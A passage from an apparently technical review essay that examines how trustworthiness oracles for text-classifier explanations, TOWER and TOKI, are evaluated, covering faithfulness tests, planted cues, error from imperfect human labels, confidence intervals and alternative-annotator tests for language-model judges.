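Nguyen Tung and colleagues list faithfulness as a threat to the validity of their results, so they also tested TOKI with two explanation methods besides LIME: word omission and a gradient method, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each word. TOKI was most accurate with LIME on all three datasets they compared. On CAMS, for example, its accuracy was 0.88 with LIME, 0.74 with word omission and 0.54 with gradients.

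These figures show how often TOKI's verdicts matched the labels, not whether the explanations were faithful. They also contain a clue that the labels themselves changed with the explanation method. Accuracy depends on the share p of cases labelled trustworthy, on sensitivity (the share of trustworthy cases that the tool accepts) and on specificity (the share of untrustworthy cases that it rejects):

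accuracy = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · specificity.

Solving this for p gives the share of trustworthy labels behind each published result:

| Explanation method | CAMS | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 62% | 91% |
| Word omission | 53% | 87% |
| Gradient | 82% | 25% |

The results for a simpler version of TOKI imply the same shares to within a percentage point, so rounding can't explain the differences. They probably arise because Nguyen Tung and colleagues created these labels by comparing each explanation with the words people had marked, so a different explanation can produce a different label even when the human marking and the prediction are the same.

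If the set of predictions was also the same for each method, as the published totals indicate, at least 65% of the HateXplain predictions count as trustworthy with LIME and untrustworthy with gradients. The classifier's reasons for each prediction were the same under both methods, so one of the two labels must be wrong about those reasons. Comparing each method's words with human markings can't show which one. LIME's higher figure could mean that the gradient method is poor and LIME's labels are mostly right, or that LIME's lists look more like human reasons than the classifier's real reasons do.

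Cho and colleagues ask whether TOWER's verdicts align with how people perceive trustworthiness, and Nguyen Tung and colleagues say that their labels reflect such perceptions. Human labels are the right evidence for a match with human perception, even though a plausible explanation can be unfaithful to the model. However, Nguyen Tung and colleagues also recommend TOKI as a "practical safety net" for software that relies on text classification. To serve that purpose, TOKI would have to catch classifiers that use bad reasons, including those whose explanations look good.

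Their paper does contain some evidence about the classifiers that doesn't depend on human labels. They attacked 11 classifiers by replacing words, using importance scores averaged over many explanations to choose the replacements. This changed the prediction for 36% of the Amazon reviews, compared with 19% for an earlier method that chose replacements by meaning alone. On HateXplain the rates were closer, at 35% and 33%. The scores therefore seem to contain information, on average, about what influences some of these classifiers, though many individual explanations could still be uninformative.

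### Deleting the words on the list

Researchers can test an individual explanation by changing the text and running the classifier again. If f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to its prediction for the text x, and E is the set of words on the list, two common measures are

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without E)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(E alone).

For a faithful list, the first should be large, because the prediction depends on the words. The second should be small, because the words alone are enough for the prediction.

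In the invented review, deleting the ten listed words lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.75, so comprehensiveness is 0.19. Keeping only those ten words lowers it to 0.44, so sufficiency is 0.50 and the classifier's prediction changes to "negative". An annotator would accept the list, but it fails this test because ten words make a very short review.

Sun points out several limits of deletion tests. A text with missing words is unlike anything the classifier was trained on, so the classifier's output may change because the text is garbled. Deletion may also remove context that other words need, and each test examines only one kind of dependence. LIME itself works by leaving words out, so a deletion test favours it over methods that work differently. Researchers should at least compare the result with the effect of deleting the same number of random words.

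In the TOKI paper's Amazon review example, deleting some of the words listed in the explanation reversed the classifier's prediction, but replacing ten highlighted words with synonyms, such as "whatsoever" for "anything" and "by" for "through", did not. Nguyen Tung and colleagues conclude that a classifier can be robust and still untrustworthy. That is possible, especially if the classifier treats the synonyms much like the original words. But the classifier may also have depended on sentence structure, which deletion damages and substitution mostly preserves. In that case, the list was at best an incomplete explanation of the prediction.

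Despite these limits, a deletion test needs only computing time, so Cho and colleagues could run one on all 328 explanations in TOWER's set without collecting more labels. The result would also fit Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because it shows how much of a prediction each list accounts for.

### Planting a cue with a known effect

In a stronger test, researchers create a case where they know what the classifier used. They choose a meaningless cue, such as an invented word, and add it to most of the training texts of one class. After training, they insert the cue into texts of another class. If the prediction changes to the first class, the classifier relies on the cue. The researchers then generate explanations for these predictions and count how often the cue ranks at the top.

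In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2022), Bastings and colleagues used this approach to compare several explanation methods on text classifiers. Some popular versions of these methods did poorly even with the simplest cues, and the results depended on the classifier, the dataset and the kind of cue. The researchers therefore recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

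Cho and colleagues had most of what such a test requires. Their noise experiment included classifiers trained on texts with a fixed sentence added for each class, and LIME explanations of those classifiers' predictions. They could have counted how often words from the added sentence appeared in LIME's explanations. If a classifier demonstrably relied on the sentence but LIME listed other words, the explanation was unfaithful, even if it looked sensible.

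Sun describes a related test that doesn't require training a new model. A language model receives a question and a passage that contradicts what it learned in training. If it would otherwise answer "Havana" but now answers "Accra", as the passage says, it must have used the passage, and a faithful explanation should highlight "Accra" there. With two conflicting passages, the answer shows which one the model used. Sun tried four explanation methods on five models and found that the position of the relevant words and the length of the text affected all four methods. Gradient-based methods were poor at identifying which passage the model had used. Highlights that did well on the usual measures of faithfulness, such as deletion tests, did not necessarily do well on this test, where the answer is known.

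A planted cue only tests whether an explanation method can reveal one conspicuous fault that researchers deliberately introduced into a classifier. A real classifier may instead rely on a combination of many weak clues, such as the length of a text and a few common words. A method that always finds an invented word could still miss that combination, so researchers should also plant cues that no single word can express.

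## Scoring a tool against imperfect human labels

Even if every word list were faithful, the published scores of TOWER and TOKI could be misleading. They measure how often a verdict matches the final human label, so a wrong label can make a correct verdict count as an error or a wrong verdict count as correct. Both sets also contain so few untrustworthy cases that a handful of labels can change the result.

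### What the scores measure

Nguyen Tung and colleagues treat "trustworthy" as the positive class, so precision is the share of the tool's "trustworthy" verdicts that match the human label. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of trustworthy cases that the tool accepts, and specificity is the share of untrustworthy cases that it rejects. The G-mean, √(sensitivity × specificity), is low if either is low.

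They also report accuracy and F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Of all these measures, only specificity is calculated solely from the untrustworthy cases, which such a tool is meant to find. Cho and colleagues instead report precision and recall for each class, so TOWER's recall for "untrustworthy" equals its specificity.

### TOWER's errors

TOWER's precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.40 for trustworthy predictions. For untrustworthy ones, they were 0.14 and 0.48. Together with the published label and error counts, these figures fit only one table:

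| Human label | TOWER: trustworthy | TOWER: untrustworthy | TOWER: undefined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 117 | 60 | 116 | 293 |
| Untrustworthy | 3 | 10 | 8 | 21 |
| Undefined | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |

Cho and colleagues set aside the errors that involve "undefined" and write that 60 of the remaining 63 were "falsely labelled *trustworthy*". That can't be right, because people labelled only 21 cases untrustworthy, so TOWER could have made at most 21 errors of that kind. The 60 are trustworthy cases that TOWER called untrustworthy, and only three errors went the other way. The correction matters for improving the tool, because it shows that TOWER was far too strict. This agrees with another remark in their discussion, that TOWER is biased against the verdict "trustworthy".

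TOWER's precision of 0.92 for acceptances is only slightly above the 0.89 that a tool would reach on this set by accepting everything. Its precision of 0.14 for rejections means that 64 of its 74 rejections contradicted the human label. If we leave out every case that either TOWER or the human label marked "undefined", TOWER accepts 117 of 177 trustworthy cases (66%) and rejects 10 of 13 untrustworthy ones (77%). These rates look much better, but they exclude the 39% of the set on which TOWER gave no definite verdict.

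Of the 63 errors, 32 (51%) came from the review datasets, so Cho and colleagues suspect that TOWER struggles with general class names such as "positive" and "negative". The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because reviews make up 46% of the set.

### TOKI and the confidence baseline

Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared TOKI with a baseline that calls a prediction untrustworthy if the classifier's confidence is below 0.9. They also tested a version of TOKI without the keyword step, which compares words directly with the class name, much as TOWER does. These are the results on the 245 directly labelled cases, with a tool that accepts everything added for comparison:

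| | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOKI | 0.922 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.737 | 0.831 |
| Confidence baseline | 0.861 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.105 | 0.312 |
| TOKI without keywords | 0.408 | 0.968 | 0.403 | 0.474 | 0.437 |
| Accept everything | 0.922 | 0.922 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

TOKI is exactly as accurate as a tool that gives every explanation the same label. Both contradict 19 of the 245 labels, and that tool's F1 is slightly higher, at 0.960 against TOKI's 0.957. On a set this unbalanced, accuracy and F1 can't show whether a trustworthiness oracle works, so Nguyen Tung and colleagues were right to choose their thresholds by G-mean.

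Two published figures need correcting. The precision of 0.968 for the version without keywords doesn't fit the rest of its row, which implies about 0.90. TOKI's accuracy also can't be 142% higher than the baseline's, as the paper's abstract claims, because the baseline scores at least 0.615 on every dataset and 142% more than that would exceed 1. The largest gap is 46%, on HateXplain, and on the direct labels it is 7%.

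### What 19 cases can show

TOKI's specificity of 0.737 means it rejected 14 of 19 cases, while the baseline's 0.105 means it rejected 2. One more or one fewer rejection would change either score by 5.3 percentage points.

For such small numbers, the textbook interval p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) is unreliable. For the baseline it would start below zero. Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

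[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

| | Untrustworthy cases rejected | Specificity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOKI | 14 of 19 | 0.74 | 0.51 to 0.88 |
| Confidence baseline | 2 of 19 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| TOKI without keywords | 9 of 19 | 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| TOWER (on its own set) | 10 of 21 | 0.48 | 0.28 to 0.68 |

TOKI's lead over the baseline is still statistically significant. Both judged the same 19 cases, so the appropriate test is a paired one, which considers only the cases where their judgments differ. Nguyen Tung and colleagues do not publish how many cases those were, but the p-value is below 0.005 for any possible number. However, the baseline is easy to beat, because it did little better than chance on this set. It rejected 11% of the untrustworthy cases and 8% of the trustworthy ones.

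TOKI's lead over the version without keywords on untrustworthy cases could be due to chance, since the p-value is 0.06 even with the most favourable overlap. On the 226 trustworthy cases, TOKI accepted 212 and the other version only 91, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The keyword step therefore clearly reduces false alarms, but its effect on finding bad predictions remains uncertain. It is also uncertain whether TOKI has higher specificity than TOWER, because their intervals overlap widely and the two sets contain different cases. TOWER's interval also doesn't account for the fact that its cases were sampled by verdict.

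CAMS and HateXplain, the larger parts of TOKI's benchmark, have hundreds of untrustworthy cases and so give narrower intervals, but their labels are derived from marked words. TOKI's specificity was only slightly higher than the baseline's on both sets, at 0.775 against 0.732 on CAMS and 0.661 against 0.605 on HateXplain. Most of its advantage there came from accepting more of the trustworthy cases, for example 94% against 54% on CAMS. The large gap in specificity appears on the direct labels, which include few untrustworthy cases.

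A developer would also want to know how often TOKI's rejections are right, which the paper doesn't report. From the counts, 14 of 28 were right, or 50%, with an interval from 33% to 67%. That is much better than TOWER's 14%, but about half of TOKI's rejections would still be wrong.

Researchers would need roughly 300 untrustworthy cases to estimate a specificity near 0.74 to within about five percentage points. Nguyen Tung and colleagues found 19 in 1,000 sampled predictions, so at that rate they would have to sample almost 16,000.

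### How wrong labels lower a good tool's score

Intervals of this kind treat the labels as correct. Suppose instead that 60 of 1,000 predictions are truly untrustworthy, and that the final labels miss 20% of these and wrongly reject 3% of the other 940:

| | Labelled untrustworthy | Labelled trustworthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly untrustworthy | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Truly trustworthy | 28 | 912 | 940 |
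| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

The annotators were right in 96% of all cases, but 28 of the 76 "untrustworthy" labels, about 37%, are wrong. A perfect tool would reject the 48 cases that were correctly labelled untrustworthy and accept the other 28, so its measured specificity would be 48/76, or 0.63. Its measured sensitivity would be 0.99.

In general, let v be the share of "untrustworthy" labels that are right. If the tool's errors are unrelated to the annotators', then

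measured specificity = v · specificity + (1 − v) · (1 − sensitivity),

where the quantities on the right are the tool's true rates. With v = 0.63, a tool that truly rejects 74% of the untrustworthy predictions and accepts 94% of the trustworthy ones would appear to have a specificity of only 0.49.

Wrong rejections lower a perfect tool's score more than missed untrustworthy predictions do, because there are so many trustworthy cases to reject by mistake. If the annotators caught all 60 untrustworthy predictions but still wrongly rejected 3% of the others, the score would rise only to 0.68. If they still missed 20% of the untrustworthy predictions but wrongly rejected only 1% of the others, it would rise to 0.84. Researchers who can check only some labels should therefore start with the rejections, as long as they don't assume the accepted cases have no errors.

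Voting helps to the extent that the annotators err independently. If three annotators did so, each missing 20% of the untrustworthy cases and wrongly rejecting 3% of the others, their majority vote would miss about 10% and wrongly reject about 0.3%. A perfect tool would then score 0.96 against the majority labels.

TOKI's measured 0.737 is above the 0.63 in the example. Either its labels are better than those in the example, its result on 19 cases was high by chance, or it makes some of the same errors as its annotators.

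### How shared errors raise a score

Take the same 1,000 cases and a tool that rejects 45 of the 60 untrustworthy predictions and wrongly rejects 47 of the other 940. Its true specificity is 0.75. What the labels show depends on which cases it gets wrong:

| | Tool's errors unrelated to the annotators' | Tool repeats all the annotators' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects, of the 48 rightly labelled untrustworthy | 36 | 45 |
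| Rejects, of the 28 wrongly labelled untrustworthy | 1 | 28 |
| Measured specificity | 0.49 | 0.96 |

The tool finds the same number of bad predictions either way, but its score nearly doubles. In the second case, it appears much better than a perfect tool, which would still get 0.63. Choosing the tool with the highest score would then mean choosing the one whose mistakes are most like the annotators' mistakes.

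Some overlap is likely for TOWER and TOKI because the annotators saw the same word lists that the tools used, and TOWER's annotators also knew its rule.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in benchmarks for checking summaries. By definition, a summary is faithful to its source only if every sentence is. They had five language models judge each sentence, then combined each model's judgements either by this strict rule or by averaging them. On two of four benchmarks, the average correlated better with the human labels for all five models. With the largest model on one of these benchmarks, the correlation was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict rule. On the other two, the average correlated better for three of the five models.

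Model errors could also favour the average, since one false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and concluded that the models were accurate enough. They infer that annotators tend to accept summaries that are mostly right, so an equally lenient automatic checker can score higher than one that follows the definition. Annotators of word lists might also accept an explanation because most of its words look sensible, which would favour any tool that counts words.

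### Estimating accuracy without correct labels

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test against an existing one that is also imperfect. In 1980 Hui and Walter published a method for estimating the error rates of both tests at once, even when nobody knows which patients are ill. It needs two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common.

Applied here, the "tests" are the tool and the final human label, and the groups could be two datasets with different shares of untrustworthy predictions. Let π be the unknown share in one dataset. Let h and t be the rates at which the human label and the tool reject truly untrustworthy predictions, and a and b the rates at which they reject trustworthy ones by mistake. The share of cases that both reject should be

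π · h · t + (1 − π) · a · b.

Similar equations describe the cases that only one test rejects. Each of the two datasets provides three independent figures, so there are six figures for six unknowns (h, t, a, b and a value of π for each dataset). Researchers can therefore solve for the unknowns if they also assume that both tests do better than chance. Without that assumption, a second solution with the two classes swapped would fit equally well.

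The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The two datasets have different shares of untrustworthy predictions.
2. The error rates of the tool and the annotators are the same in both.
3. Once we know whether a prediction is trustworthy, an error by the annotators makes an error by the tool neither more nor less likely.

The first condition is easy to satisfy. The second is doubtful, because a tool that compares words with class names may do worse on "negative" than on "Christianity", and people may find some subjects harder than others. Errors shared by the tool and the annotators violate the third. The method would then count some of these shared errors as correct answers and overestimate the accuracy of both.

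The method uses all six figures to estimate six unknowns, so it can't also test these assumptions. It would also be of little use with about 20 untrustworthy cases spread over several datasets. It would be more promising with a third source of evidence that doesn't depend on the word list, such as planted cues that researchers have checked for their effect on the classifier.

### Comparing the tool with another person

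Perfect agreement with people is an unreasonable target if people disagree with one another. A more useful test is whether the tool agrees with the annotators as well as another annotator would. Comparing everyone with the majority label is unfair to the tool, because each annotator's own vote helped decide that label. If three people label at random by tossing coins, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, while a tool that also tossed a coin would agree only 50% of the time.

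The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed for language models, solves this by leaving out one annotator at a time. It works as follows:

1. Leave out annotator j. For each case, calculate what share of the remaining annotators agree with j, and what share agree with the model.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as j, and how often j does at least as well as the model. Call these shares ρ(model) and ρ(j).
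3. Test whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(j) − ε. The margin ε allows the model to be a little worse because it is cheaper.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases. To compare models, they average ρ(model) over all annotators and call the result the average advantage probability. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed with some form of prompt.

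The procedure doesn't require a language model, so researchers could apply it to TOKI. But its standard version is too lenient when one class is rare. Suppose TOKI's three participants had been unanimous on all 245 cases. A tool that labels every case trustworthy would then do worse than the left-out annotator on the 19 untrustworthy cases and equally well on the rest. Its disadvantage of 7.8 points is well within the margin of 15, so it would pass against all three annotators. TOKI would get the same result, because it also contradicts 19 labels. Trustworthiness labels would need the modified version that Calderon and colleagues propose for imbalanced labels.

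A second limitation is that each annotator must have labelled enough cases, because the test compares the model with each one separately. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only 10 pairs each, so the individual tests had too little statistical power to be informative. The study relied on the advantage probability instead.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. All three researchers behind the original test are on the team. Their version repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and three human labels for each, calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one label per case with the model's and calculates alpha again. The model passes if, in at least about 95% of the samples,

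alpha with the model > alpha without it − 0.1 · (1 − alpha without it).

The last term lets disagreement grow by up to a tenth. Because alpha corrects for chance, a tool no longer benefits from accepting everything. In the example with unanimous participants, alpha would fall from 1 to 0.47 with the tool that accepts everything and to 0.68 with TOKI. Neither tool would pass, since there is no margin when annotators are unanimous, but the test would show that TOKI is better.

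Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). With the best prompt for each, they passed in 95 (47%). One image dataset also had correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but the images show everyday objects and animals, for which a correct answer exists.

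### What a language model would need to replace an annotator

A language model could take over the annotator's task of reading the text, guessing its class and judging the word list. To justify this, researchers would first need separate labels from three people for the same cases. TOKI's procedure produced these labels, though the published totals don't show the individual votes. TOWER's procedure produced only two labels for most cases.

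They would also need more cases than is usually recommended. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 are often enough, but that more are needed when there are only two possible labels or few annotators. Studies already use smaller sets; the check in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), for example, used three graduate students and sets of 74 and 72 cases. A hundred cases like TOKI's would include about eight untrustworthy ones, so a model could pass or fail because of two or three labels. A more reasonable minimum would be 100 untrustworthy cases, with a separate result for them.

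The human annotators must also agree with each other well enough for their labels to be worth reproducing. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Nobody has published an alpha for TOWER's or TOKI's labels.

Researchers should choose the model and prompt before the test, using separate cases. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automatic grading, at least one combination of model and prompt passed the alternative annotator test for 90 of 103 grading criteria (87%), but only 42% of all 5,787 combinations passed. The study made about 56 attempts per criterion, so some combinations may have passed by luck. Passing on one kind of text also doesn't guarantee passing on another. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, every model passed on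 restaurant reviews with the standard prompt, and none passed on one of the hate speech datasets.

Passing would justify replacing only one of the three annotators. Three copies of the same model would tend to make the same errors, so a vote among them would correct little. Since the tests compare the model with people, they can't reveal errors that both make. A model that accepts sensible-looking lists as readily as the annotators do could easily pass.

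A model that did pass would itself be a trustworthiness oracle, so TOKI would have to be more accurate or cheaper to run. TOKI is not obviously faster, since it took about 98 seconds per case on the direct labels, mostly to generate the LIME explanations, which a language model would also need.
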